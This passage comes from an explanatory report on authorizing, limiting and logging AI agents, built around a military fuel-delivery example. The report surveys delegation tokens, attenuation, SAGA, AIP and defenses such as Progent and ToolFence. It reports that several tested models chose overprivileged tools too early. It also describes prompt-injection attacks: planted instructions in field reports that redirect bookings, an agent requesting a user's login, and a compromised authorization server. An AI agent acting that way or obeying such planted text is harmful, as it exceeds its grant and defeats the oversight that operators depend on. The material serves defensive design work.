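  "audience": "stock-database",
  "scope":    "read-stock",
  "expires":  "Tuesday 20:15"
}
```

The standard lets a server skip step 1, but then anyone who stole Ortiz's token could exchange it for others. The standard also doesn't require the new token to name both parties, so two systems can follow it and produce very different logs.

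On Tuesday evening, the planning agent gets another token in the same way, this time for calling the transport agent. That token has to remain valid until the job is done, because Ortiz will be asleep when the transport agent is ready to book. The transport agent can't forward it to the booking service, which isn't its audience. At 02:14 on Wednesday, the transport agent therefore makes its own exchange, with the planning agent's token as the subject token, and receives this:

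```
{
  "issuer":   "authorization server",
  "subject":  "Capt. Ortiz",
  "actor":    { "name": "transport-agent",
                "earlier actor": "planning-agent" },
  "audience": "vehicle-booking",
  "scope":    "reserve-tankers",
  "limits":   "4 tankers, Site B, by Thursday 06:00",
  "expires":  "Wednesday 02:20"
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and any earlier actors are nested inside it. Under the standard, a service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to grant access. If the transport battalion distrusts the planning agent, the authorization server has to refuse the exchange, because the booking service may not refuse the request for that reason. The server also writes the chain of actors without either agent signing it, so a compromised server could insert any names.

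Ordinary OAuth scopes are short labels such as "reserve-tankers", with no place for a number or a deadline. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can carry these details. An agent can also request more access than intended. If it lists "read" and "write" in one request that names both the stock database and the booking service, it is asking for both kinds of access at both services, so separate requests are safer.

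### How authority shrinks

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, separates several things that people tend to call permission. A user has authority over certain resources and actions. A task grant gives an agent part of that authority under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit consent to a sensitive step. Having a tool is also distinct from being authorized to use it. For example, the planning agent may include software that can approve orders without being authorized to approve any.

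Attenuation is the rule that authority can only stay the same or shrink each time someone passes it on. For a single request, it can be written as an intersection, meaning that an action must be in all four sets:

allowed actions = user's authority ∩ task grant ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ resource's policy

The ceiling is the most an agent may do, whoever it is working for. The owner of the database or service sets the resource's policy. Where a permission is a number, the smallest of the four values applies. The table gives an example with invented permissions.

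| Agent and action | Ortiz's authority | Task grant | Agent's ceiling | Resource's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent reads stock levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Planning agent opens personnel files | Some files | No | No | Humans only | Refused |
| Planning agent approves a supply order | Yes | No | No | Humans only | Refused |
| Transport agent reads stock levels | Yes | No | No | Supply staff and their agents | Refused |
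| Transport agent reserves tankers | Up to 10 | Up to 4 | Up to 20 | Up to 6 | Up to 4 |
| Transport agent reads route-security reports | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The transport agent's grant comes from the planning agent, which can't pass on more than it received. If the transport agent started a helper to make the booking, the helper's limit could be two or four tankers, but not five. The resource's policy applies when an agent uses a permission, not when it passes one on. For example, the booking service might refuse the planning agent's own requests but still accept the transport agent's request under authority the planning agent passed on.

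In the last row of the table, the rule blocks the transport agent from reading the route-security reports it needs to plan a safe delivery, because Ortiz isn't allowed to see them. The agent could read the reports under authority from its own battalion and use Ortiz's authority only for the booking. That would work, but the route it sends back would be based on reports she can't open, so someone has to decide how much the route may reveal to her. It would also give people a way to misuse a trusted agent's access.

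Even when perfectly enforced, attenuation checks only one request at a time, so the booking service still needs a running total for the whole task. Attenuation also doesn't check whether the original grant was sensible. If Ortiz typed 40 instead of 4, it would ensure only that nobody exceeded 40, though here her own limit of ten would catch the mistake.

### Can an agent have a clearance or a need to know?

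Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets a person see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for official work. The first two conditions are hard to apply to software, which has no past to investigate and no legal standing to sign an agreement.

The department's access rules don't require agents to have a security clearance. Under the 2024 instruction, a system owner could authorize an agent without one to read a Secret database.

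Need-to-know is easier to apply because it depends on the job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend nearly the same rule: each agent should have only the minimum access its approved tasks require. The planning agent needs to know fuel stocks for three sites over 72 hours, and that need ends when the job is done.

But an agent may need information that some readers of its output aren't entitled to see. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will receive its output. If the planning agent reports only to Ortiz, the formula already does this because it includes her authority. If the agent posts to a channel that 20 staff members read, the safe rule is to give it only the permissions that all 20 share, which might leave it too few to be useful. South found no popular protocol for agents that serve several people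 with different permissions.

Agents that work continuously, like those planned for Agent Network, may not be acting for any particular user. The formula then has no user's authority to include, so only the agent's ceiling, its task and the resources' policies limit what the agent can read. Using the sponsor's authority instead would be arbitrary, because a sponsor answers for the agent but may have no need to see what it collects. The system would have to check whether each recipient may see a finding when delivering it.

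### How research systems enforce the limits

With token exchange, an authorization server narrows the permissions at each step. South notes that this centralizes control but adds a delay, and that some other tokens let the holder narrow permissions without contacting a server. Researchers have proposed both approaches for agents.

In an early proposal called authenticated delegation, users register their agents and issue them delegation tokens based on OAuth. Software translates a user's plain-language instructions into structured permissions, which someone can then review. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposal and notes that nobody had implemented or evaluated it in a real system.

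Syros and colleagues designed, built and tested SAGA. In SAGA, a central service called the Provider verifies each user's identity and keeps a register of users and agents. For each agent, the owner writes a contact policy specifying which other agents may contact it and how often. In the fuel example, Lieutenant Shaw's policy might let any planning agent in the brigade contact the transport agent.

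Before the planning agent makes contact, the Provider checks Shaw's policy and supplies a one-time key for the transport agent. The two agents use this key to work out a shared secret. The transport agent then issues a token, encrypted with that secret, that has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The planning agent attaches the token to each request, and the Provider is not involved in the exchange.

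The team tested eight kinds of attack, including connecting without a certificate, using an expired token, using a token issued to another agent and trying to register copies of an agent. SAGA blocked seven. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long and how often the agent used it. With the two agents and the Provider each on a different continent, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task. This was less than 0.6 percent of the total time even for the fastest task, which took about 28 seconds.

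SAGA controls who may contact an agent, not what that agent may then do elsewhere. It could stop unauthorized parties from contacting the transport agent, but it couldn't enforce the four-tanker limit. If an agent copies itself along with its keys, it gains no new powers, but SAGA treats the copy as the original.

The tests assumed that the Provider was honest. Two members of the SAGA team and a colleague later dropped that assumption in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026). They showed that a compromised Provider could admit users without verifying them, so nobody could trace their agents to a real person. It could also hand out extra keys to agents that the policy excludes, or ignore an owner's request to shut an agent down.

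The strongest defense proposed has several replicas of the Provider agree on every operation, but it handled only about 1 percent as many of the most common requests as ordinary SAGA. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95 percent of the original capacity, and sending the Provider test requests kept about 85 percent, but both methods are designed to detect misbehavior, possibly after an intruder has gained access. A hybrid design reserves the strongest defense for the most privileged agents. A military authorization server would be in a similar position to the Provider, because every delegation depends on it.

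**Macaroons.** A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without asking anyone. The booking service starts with a secret key and computes a code over the token's identifier. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new code from the old one:

new code = HMAC(old code, restriction)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a message and is impractical to reverse. The planning agent could add the restriction "no more than 4 tankers" and pass on only the new code. The transport agent could add further restrictions, but it couldn't remove that one without the old code. The booking service recomputes the series of codes from its secret key and checks that the result matches the code it received.

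*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) points out that verifying a macaroon requires the secret key, so anyone who can do it could also forge one. This matters little if only the booking service checks its own tokens, but it is a serious weakness if ten services share a key. The codes also don't show who added each restriction, so a macaroon can limit a chain of agents without identifying them.

Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that gives agents tokens called macaroons and chooses each token's permissions by how well they match the meaning of the task. The cryptography prevents a later agent from expanding those permissions, but it can't verify that the initial choice was right.

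The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which Prakash designed, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The first block of a token states the user's grant, including its scope, spending limit and expiry, and how many times agents may pass it on. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block that names the next agent, narrows the permissions and gives a purpose. The last agent can add a block that reports the result. A service checks every block and rejects the token if any block exceeds the limits set by earlier ones.

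The 2020 standard for OAuth token exchange lets a server nest earlier actors in the token. Prakash therefore overstates the difference between token exchange and AIP by arguing that token exchange leaves no record of the original delegation chain. AIP's advantage is that each delegating agent signs its own step, so investigators don't have to rely on one server's record.

Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with two agents using a Google model, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds. All the tests ran on one computer, so they are weak evidence of how AIP would perform on a congested military network.

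AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in a security test, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. It missed a delegation beyond the permitted depth and one with an empty purpose field because, unlike AIP, it had no rules against them. An agent could satisfy AIP's purpose rule by writing "fuel" in the field.

AIP has other gaps that matter for military use. Its spending limits apply to each token, and it doesn't track an agent's total spending. By default, the agent that did the work reports its own result. AIP also doesn't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. It has no post-quantum signatures, and replacing its Ed25519 elliptic-curve signatures with ML-DSA-87 would increase each block to roughly 7,500 bytes, judging by key and signature sizes. A single delegation would then nearly fill the space that many web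 servers allow for a header line.

### Drafts for agents that call several services

The booking service may have to call a fleet database and a driver roster before it can reserve the tankers. Those systems might be able to identify only the booking service as the caller. Transaction Tokens are meant to fix this. The first service exchanges the incoming access token for a short-lived one that carries the original user and purpose, and the internal services pass that token along. A version for agents adds fields for the agent and the principal it acts for.

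Sources disagree about whether Transaction Tokens also narrow permissions. NIST describes them as a way to help ensure authority shrinks as agents delegate it. Prakash says the agent version has no rules for this, so each service receives the same authority as the one before it. If Prakash is right, the driver roster in the fuel example would receive permission to reserve trucks even though it doesn't need that permission.

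Another draft, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, covers applications with separate authorization servers. Suppose the booking service has its own authorization server. Software acting for Ortiz could request a signed statement addressed to that server from the identity service she has already logged in to. The software could then exchange the statement at that server for an access token. Ortiz wouldn't have to log in again, and the identity service could refuse connections that its administrators hadn't approved.

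The Identity Assertion grant and the agent version of Transaction Tokens were not yet finished standards when these sources described them in 2026. NIST listed the grant among emerging standards, and in March Prakash cited revision 04 of the agent version of Transaction Tokens as an IETF draft.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's proposal to the IETF, says that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of tokens, so organizations invent their own. The proposal would standardize the fields used to represent these actors. Its April version was due to expire on November 1, 2026, as IETF drafts do unless renewed. Until there is a common format, the Army and the Air Force may log the same delegation differently, and someone will have to write software to match the records.

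### What the log should contain

For a request that passed through two agents, an investigator needs more than the basic log entry that the 2024 instruction requires. McGuinness separates three names that systems often confuse: the registered client program, the person who authorized the action and the actor that carried it out. An entry for the 02:14 booking might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps an investigator find out |
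|---|---|---|
| Authorizing person | Capt. Ortiz | Whose authority the agent used |
| Acting agent | Transport agent, version 7, copy 2 | Which software to stop and examine |
| Earlier agents | Planning agent, version 3, copy 1 | How the job reached the transport agent |
| Client program | Battalion logistics application | Which installation requested the token |
| Grant | Grant number, limits, expiry, time of approval | Whether Ortiz had approved this kind of request |
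| Request | Reserve 4 tankers for Site B | What the agent tried to do |
| Decision | Allowed under booking policy 12 | Which rule the service applied |
| Transaction number | The same in every system involved | Which entries in other logs belong to this job |
| Time | Wednesday 02:14:07 | The order of events |

The log should contain an identifier for the token rather than the token itself, because a thief might be able to reuse a logged token. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise recording the chain of grants whenever one agent delegates to another, and giving each delegation an expiry time. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a human approve any request to delete logs.

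The same agencies recommend mutual TLS between agents for non-repudiation, which means being able to prove later that a particular principal took an action. Mutual TLS isn't enough for that, because the agent's signature covers only the handshake, not the request for four tankers. The booking service can verify at the time that the request came from the agent, but it could alter its log afterward and the signature wouldn't reveal the change. The agencies separately recommend signing commands. If the transport agent signed each booking request, an investigator could check the signature without relying on the booking service.

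### How shared credentials and local accounts spoil the record

If three agents share a key, the "acting agent" field can identify only the key, not which agent used it. Investigators might be able to work out which agent made a request by comparing the time of the request with each agent's own records, if those records were kept and the clocks agreed. They still couldn't rule out a thief with a copy of the key. NIST regards such gaps as especially serious in fields that depend on non-repudiation, such as finance and health care. Military orders seem to need non-repudiation at least as much.

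Agents that run on a user's own computer can cause the same problem without anyone deliberately sharing a password. Suppose Ortiz logs in to her workstation with her smart card and starts the planning agent. The operating system runs it under her account, so it can open her files and use her existing connections. When it queries the stock database, the query is logged under Ortiz's name, even if she is away from her desk.

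NIST adds that local agents are hard to list in a central registry and suggests running them in a tightly controlled container. For the log to distinguish the agent's actions from Ortiz's, the container would also need its own credential and no access to Ortiz's open sessions.

An agent may also ask for a password. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, has a feature for requesting more information from the user. The protocol warns against using it for sensitive information, but NIST points out that someone could use it to request a login. If Ortiz entered hers, the agent could impersonate her from then on, and even a carefully designed delegation system would not record it.

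### What a complete log can't settle

Suppose every field is correct, the four tankers reach Site B on time, and Site C runs out of diesel that afternoon. The log shows that the planning agent read both sites' consumption reports and sent the fuel to Site B, but not why it gave Site B priority. The agent may have misread a figure or made a reasonable choice based on bad data.

Investigators could rerun the agent on saved inputs, but the result might differ. The agent's written reasoning, if someone kept it, is useful evidence but may not accurately describe what drove the decision. Keeping everything also creates very large logs with a lot of repetition. In one example from the Five Eyes guidance, several agents with narrow roles jointly approve a payment, and nobody can determine which one caused an error.

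A recorded human approval may also not mean that someone reviewed the request. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Ortiz's name is on the 02:14 booking because she approved that type of request in advance, and she did not look at this one. SUDP, a research system that Zhou and Zhang describe, links each approval to a standardized description of the operation. This would show what she agreed to, though not whether she thought about it.

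Several people could reasonably share the blame for Site C. Ortiz set the task, an approver accepted the planning agent's software, a developer built it, and a clerk may have entered the wrong stock figure. The guidance tells organizations to define legal accountability in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. The brigade would therefore have to decide, before the agents start work, whether Ortiz is accountable for a bad plan that she had no practical way to check.

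## How does a system decide what an agent may do?

In the fuel example, a chain of signed tokens can show the stock database that the planning agent is working for Captain Ortiz, but the database still has to decide whether to answer the agent's query. Military rules give the database's owner three ways to make that decision, and all three are easier to use if someone knows in advance what the agent will need.

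### Explicit, dynamic and hybrid access

Under explicit access, someone approves an account by name, and the account receives entitlements, which the Department of Defense's 2024 access instruction defines as permissions to use particular resources. When the planning agent connects, the database checks whether its account has the right entitlement. The result stays the same until someone changes the entitlement, regardless of the time of day or threat level.

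Dynamic access needs no account, because the system checks each request against the resource owner's rule. The rule can depend on the situation as well as the user, including the time of day, the user's location and the threat level.

Hybrid access combines entitlements and attributes. The system may check both an entitlement and the user's current attributes, or software may check the attributes first and then grant the entitlement automatically. In the second case, the software must recheck attributes such as clearance and need-to-know every day, and remove the entitlement within 48 hours if a change requires it. The 48-hour deadline applies to changes in a person's attributes, so a new version of the planning agent's model wouldn't necessarily trigger it.

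Security engineers more often use the terms role-based and attribute-based access control. In a role-based system, an administrator attaches permissions to a role such as "supply planner", and anyone who holds the role gets all of those permissions. Explicit access often works this way, though an owner can also grant entitlements to an account one by one. Dynamic access is attribute-based control, and its rules can include a role as one of the attributes.

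Roles are easy to review, but a supply planner's role covers everything a supply planner might do in a year. Attributes could limit the planning agent to three sites for 72 hours, but they have to be accurate and recent, and the instruction requires the services that supply them to state when they last verified each one. It also bars system administrators from relying on dynamic access alone, so a human must approve the account of an agent that does an administrator's work.

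### One request from start to finish

Many systems split authorization between two components. A policy decision point checks a request against the rules and allows or denies it. A policy enforcement point sits between the agent and the resource and enforces that decision. The instruction doesn't use these terms, but it requires an "authorization mechanism" that may be inside or outside the system it protects. NIST points to a specification called AuthZEN, which standardizes how other software communicates with these components. With a common format, one decision point could serve many databases.

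At 20:05 on Tuesday, the planning agent asks how much diesel Site B has. With dynamic access, the request could go like this:

1. The enforcement point in front of the stock database intercepts the query and checks the agent's certificate and token.
2. It sends the decision point the agent's name, the action (read), the record (Site B's diesel stock) and the details of Ortiz's grant.
3. The decision point finds the owner's rule for stock records and collects the attributes that the rule mentions.
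4. It answers "allow", with the condition that the agent may see only the three sites in its task.
5. The enforcement point runs the query with that condition, returns the figure and logs the decision. For dynamic access, the log must include the attributes that the rule used.

| Attribute | Value on Tuesday evening | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Planning agent, version 3, approval still valid | Agent registry |
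| Authorizing person | Capt. Ortiz, supply officer, Secret clearance | Personnel and security records |
| Task | Read stock at three sites for 72 hours | Ortiz's grant |
| Record | Fuel stock, Site B, Secret | Label on the record |
| Machine | Approved server on the Secret network | Attestation |
| Situation | 20:05, normal threat level | Clock and operations center |

If Ortiz had moved to another post that afternoon, the decision point would have refused the query as soon as her record showed the change, whereas an explicit entitlement would have kept working until someone removed it.

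Neither component should be part of the agent's model. Developers often write a limit into the model's instructions, such as "always ask before deleting". Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, argues that this isn't equivalent to an enforcement point, because the model can ignore the instruction or an attacker can override it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several common frameworks for building agents, found that they controlled which tools an agent had but did not, by default, authorize each call.

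### Why least privilege is hard for agents

Least privilege is the principle that a user or program should have only the access its job requires. The 2024 instruction requires it for privileged users and limits service accounts to the entitlements they need. A backup program's needs are clear from its code, but the planning agent works toward a goal and may discover new needs along the way. For example, it may find halfway through that a pump at Site B is broken and that it needs the maintenance records. The work stops if Ortiz's grant leaves those records out. But if she grants everything the agent might need, most of that access will go unused in normal work and still be available when the agent makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over.

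The agent may also have several ways to reach the same goal. Suppose it can forecast demand from the three sites' own reports, or it can download the whole division's stock records and send them to a forecasting service. The second plan may genuinely need every permission it asks for, so trimming unused permissions wouldn't help. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege therefore has to begin with the choice of plan. They express it as a search for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies

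A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent already has. If no such plan exists, the agent can ask for a specific extension or offer a more modest result.

Sometimes plans can't be ranked by how much access they need. One plan might read personnel rosters without sending them anywhere, while another shares stock levels with a contractor. Each plan needs a permission that the other doesn't, so someone has to decide which exposure is worse.

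Agents often don't make the safer choice, even when it is clear. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. The team made the ordinary tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. Six models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30 percent of tasks, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9 percent. GPT-5.2 stayed below 10 percent, but it switched more often as more ordinary tools failed. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

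Newer models may do better, since the strongest ones tested already did fairly well. But the tasks were easier than real ones in one respect. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the benchmark's reviewers discarded cases where it was unclear which tool had more privilege.

Labeling each tool with its privilege level makes agents somewhat less likely to choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 tasks on eight models. The labels reduced overprivileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the switch to more powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, but even in the best case the share of tasks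 finished without a high-risk tool rose from 18.8 to only 51.1 percent. On a military network with unreliable links, ordinary tools would often fail with connection errors, so an enforcement point should withhold the powerful tools until the agent has shown a need for them.

### Permissions for each task and checks on each call

An agent affects other systems through tool calls, which are structured requests containing a tool's name and arguments such as a site or a quantity. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the user's request into rules for these calls before the agent reads any outside text. For the fuel job, one rule might allow the booking tool only if the destination is Site B and there are at most four tankers. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

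As the agent learns more, the language model can propose new rules. A solver, which is software that proves statements in formal logic, then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones blocked. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, Progent adopts new rules P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs someone or something to approve it, so a prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a consumption report, may fool the model that writes the rules but can't widen the agent's access by itself.

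In the main tests, however, Progent automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates in those tests therefore reflect how well the language model wrote the rules rather than the solver's guarantee. Most of the reduction came from the first set of rules, which cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 39.9 to 2.5 percent before any updates.

Progent assumes that the user's request is honest and that the attacker can't change the agent's model or its built-in instructions. It also can't stop an attack that stays within the rules. If the planning agent may send fuel to either Site B or Site C, false data could lead it to choose the wrong one.

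*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) adds a check on where each sensitive value came from. Suppose the transport agent may book tankers and reads a road report containing a planted instruction to send them to Site D. ToolFence would block the call even though the tool and the number of tankers are correct, because the destination has to come from Ortiz's order. ToolFence also limits how often an agent can use each permission. It reserves a use before the call goes out, so two copies of an agent can't both make a booking that Ortiz approved once.

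If a legitimate step needs a permission that the original plan left out, a separate language model reviews the request. Li and colleagues measured each part's effect by removing the parts one at a time. Without the checks on arguments, the share of attacks that succeeded in one test rose from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. Without the reviewer, the agent completed 35.8 percent of its tasks under attack, down from 44.3 percent and worse than with no defense.

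The reviewer is also a weak point. It sometimes granted permissions that were too broad, and attackers could make a harmful step look necessary for the job by spreading instructions across many records. ToolFence also failed when the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking where a value came from doesn't help if an attacker has already deceived the user who supplied it.

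### Limits based on what the agent has already done

A system that checks each call separately may let an agent read a confidential file and then send an email, without detecting that the email contains the file. Muruaga's proposal, the Agentic Principal Chain, keeps a record of the session and refuses prohibited combinations. For example, once an agent had read the route-security reports, it could no longer message a contractor. When one agent delegates to another, the intersection rule narrows the second agent's permissions, and the first agent's prohibitions apply to it in addition to its own.

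Muruaga tested the idea by assuming that the attacker already controlled the model. The test software inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call. The system blocked every attempt to steal data. Checking combinations can't catch a single harmful action, such as changing a record, so for those the system checks whether the action fits the purpose declared at the start. This check reduced the success rate of manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 percent.

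The guarantee against prohibited combinations holds only if someone has listed all of them and the system decides requests one at a time. It also covers only a single session, so an agent that kept its notes could read the reports on Tuesday and message the contractor in a new session on Wednesday.

### Control of where information may flow

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as software processes it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two kinds. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. Anything made from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels:

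readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2)

Suppose the operations officer and the commander may read both the stock levels and the route-security reports, while Ortiz may read only the stock levels and Lieutenant Shaw only the reports. A delivery plan based on both sources could go only to the operations officer and the commander. The rule would keep Ortiz from seeing the plan she asked for unless someone approved an exception.

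The agent Prudentia keeps untrusted text in sealed variables. Its planning model can pass a variable to a tool or to an isolated second model without reading the contents. If the planning model opens the variable, the system labels everything it does afterward as untrusted, and sensitive actions then require human approval. Unlike earlier systems, Prudentia shows the planning model the labels and rules so that it can look for a way to do the task with fewer approvals.

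Prudentia blocks prompt injections by design if the labels are right and the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. It doesn't catch ordinary errors. If the planning agent misread 3,000 liters as 30,000 when placing an order, Prudentia wouldn't detect the mistake because the labels would still be correct.

### How well these controls work

Each row of the table compares an agent without the defense to one with it. ASB, AgentDojo, AgentLAB and WASP are benchmarks that expose an agent to simulated attacks while it does office or web tasks.

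| System | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, from Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, from Shi and colleagues | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| ToolFence, from Li and colleagues | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ToolFence, from Li and colleagues | AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |
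| Agentic Principal Chain, from Muruaga | AgentDojo, inserted data-theft calls | 75–100% → 0% | 8.6 or 13.9 points lower, depending on settings |
| Prudentia, from Kolluri and colleagues | WASP, four OpenAI models | 14.6–61.1% → 0% | The same or higher |

The figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the teams used different models and attacks. Even on AgentDojo, attack rates for the undefended agents differed widely. ToolFence's zero is a test result that a cleverer attack might change, while Prudentia's follows from its design as long as its assumptions hold.

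Of the results in the table, AgentLAB's are the most worrying for the military because its attacks unfold over many steps and another AI system refined them in advance, which is closer to what a capable adversary would do. ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate of the defenses tested on AgentLAB, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded.

Attack rates also leave out drawbacks that matter to users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommends also measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users. Li and colleagues found that ToolFence increased the average time for a task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, while tasks took an average of 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, an earlier information-flow system.

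For the transport agent, checking arguments probably offers the most protection for the least work, because Ortiz already knows the destination, deadline and number of tankers. An agent that continuously scans intelligence systems has no such expected values to check against. Its main risk is where its findings go, so information-flow control fits better, but that control needs good labels.

### When permitted records add up to a secret

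An agent can reveal a secret by combining records it is allowed to open. Dividing Site B's diesel stock by its daily consumption gives the number of days the site can keep operating. With the tanker bookings and the delivery deadline as well, a reader could work out when a convoy will be on the road. Security officials call this aggregation. Under Executive Order 13526, they may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together the items reveal something that they don't reveal separately.

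A clerk rarely has time to compare every site's stock with every booking, but an agent can do it in minutes, and may do so simply because the comparison improves its forecast. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction has no rule on aggregating records. Under the instruction, owners set conditions for their own resources, but the owner of the stock database can't see what the agent has read in the booking system.

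Systems that use information-flow labels usually give a result the strictest label among its sources. This rule alone can't detect when combined data is more sensitive than any single source. If the stock, consumption and booking records are all Secret, the combined picture is also labeled Secret, even if it deserves Top Secret.

Limits based on session history work better, because an administrator can directly prohibit a combination of records. But someone has to think of the combination first. A network with 100 kinds of records has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Analysts could focus on a few dangerous subjects, such as unit locations and movement times, and accept that they will miss others.

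Many dangerous combinations of data are also necessary for an agent's work. The planning agent has to compare stock with consumption, so prohibiting that comparison would make it useless. A better option is to let it do the calculation in a restricted environment and release only the order for 30,000 liters. The brigade could also limit how much data an agent can read. An agent that supplies three sites has no reason to read the stock levels of 40, even if each query would be acceptable alone.

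Spreading the work over several agents makes aggregation harder to notice. One agent might read stock levels, another might read bookings, and both might report to a third. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analyzing permissions at the design stage to find agents whose access could combine across security domains. That analysis could identify the third agent as the one to watch, but it would require an accurate list of agents and their connections.

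### Labels that software can trust

A decision point needs a label to identify a document about fuel convoys as sensitive, though a person could guess this without one. Under the 2024 instruction, resources hosted on several systems should carry tags so that each system can apply the right rules. The department's intelligence and security office sets the security policy for tags to complement the AI office's labeling standards.

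A "Secret" label isn't enough to establish need-to-know, because thousands of people and programs on SIPRNet have access at that level. To decide whether the planning agent needs a record, the system also needs a label that gives the record's subject, the unit it concerns and perhaps the purposes its owner allows. Kolluri and colleagues' lists of readers are more precise, but someone would have to update them whenever an officer changed posts or a new agent started.

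Every default for handling unlabeled files has a drawback. If the system refuses to open them, agents can't use much of an old archive. If it allows access, one forgotten intelligence report may end up in a routine summary. If it treats them all as highly sensitive, each result gets the strictest label of its sources, so after reading enough files the agent can hardly send its work to anyone. Keeping data in sealed variables delays this last problem.

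Small error rates in labeling matter more for agents because they read so many records. If one record in 100 is labeled too low, an agent that reads 100 records has about a 63 percent chance of handling at least one mislabeled record. The enforcement point would then work as designed but apply the wrong rule, and the log would show nothing unusual.

To assign integrity labels, a system must know who wrote each part of the data. In the WASP tests, Kolluri and colleagues marked a website's buttons as trusted and its users' posts as untrusted. A consumption report could work the same way, with a trusted field for liters and an untrusted one for comments. That would keep an instruction planted in the comments away from the planning model, but it wouldn't help if the attacker could change the number of liters.

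Labels on what agents write are the hardest to get right. If an agent labels its own output, a mistake or a planted instruction could lead it to mark a Secret summary as unclassified. Ordinary code should therefore calculate the label from the sources, and only an authorized person should lower it. Prudentia has no general function for lowering the confidentiality of data, because its designers thought the right decision depended too much on the situation. Its users approve particular disclosures instead. The Pentagon's plan to use AI in its classification process might help with the backlog of unlabeled files, but any mistake in labeling a file would affect every later decision about it.

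### When human approval helps

Approval is most useful for rare actions that are hard to undo and that the approver understands. For example, Ortiz can judge whether four tankers should leave for Site B. When people reviewed Progent's initial rules and every proposed expansion, successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark fell to zero. Only 6 percent of the updates were expansions, so the reviewers could ignore the rest. At that rate, a busy agent that proposed 1,000 updates a day might still give reviewers 60 requests.

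NIST warns that frequent requests lead people to approve without reading, and compares this to attacks in which a thief with a stolen password floods the owner's phone with login prompts until the owner taps "yes". Li and colleagues cite evidence that users accept the vast majority of agents' permission requests. Most of these requests are probably legitimate, so the high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the occasional harmful request looks like the dozens of harmless ones before it.

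Better access rules can reduce how often an agent needs human approval. In Kolluri and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to get approval for every consequential action needed about 48 approvals per benchmark run. Basic information-flow control cut this to 32 without reducing the number of tasks completed, and Prudentia lowered approvals by a factor of up to 2.9 compared with the original agent. Prudentia also finished 59.1 percent of tasks with no human involvement, compared with 24.3 percent for the original agent.

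Prudentia needs fewer of these approvals because it asks the user to approve data instead of individual actions. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. A careless approval can then do more harm, because any instruction hidden in the email would also become trusted. The tests don't show how often this would happen, since the team assumed that users would approve legitimate requests and stop harmful ones. A tired officer working at night may not do this reliably.

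*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that accountable people must decide which actions need approval before an agent starts, and that the agent must not decide this while running. In one of its examples, a cyber-defense agent may quickly isolate a threat for a limited time but needs an operator to confirm any permanent change to security policy. This suits military work, where waiting for approval can also do harm. Under Ortiz's similar arrangement, the transport agent can reserve tankers overnight but can't send them out.

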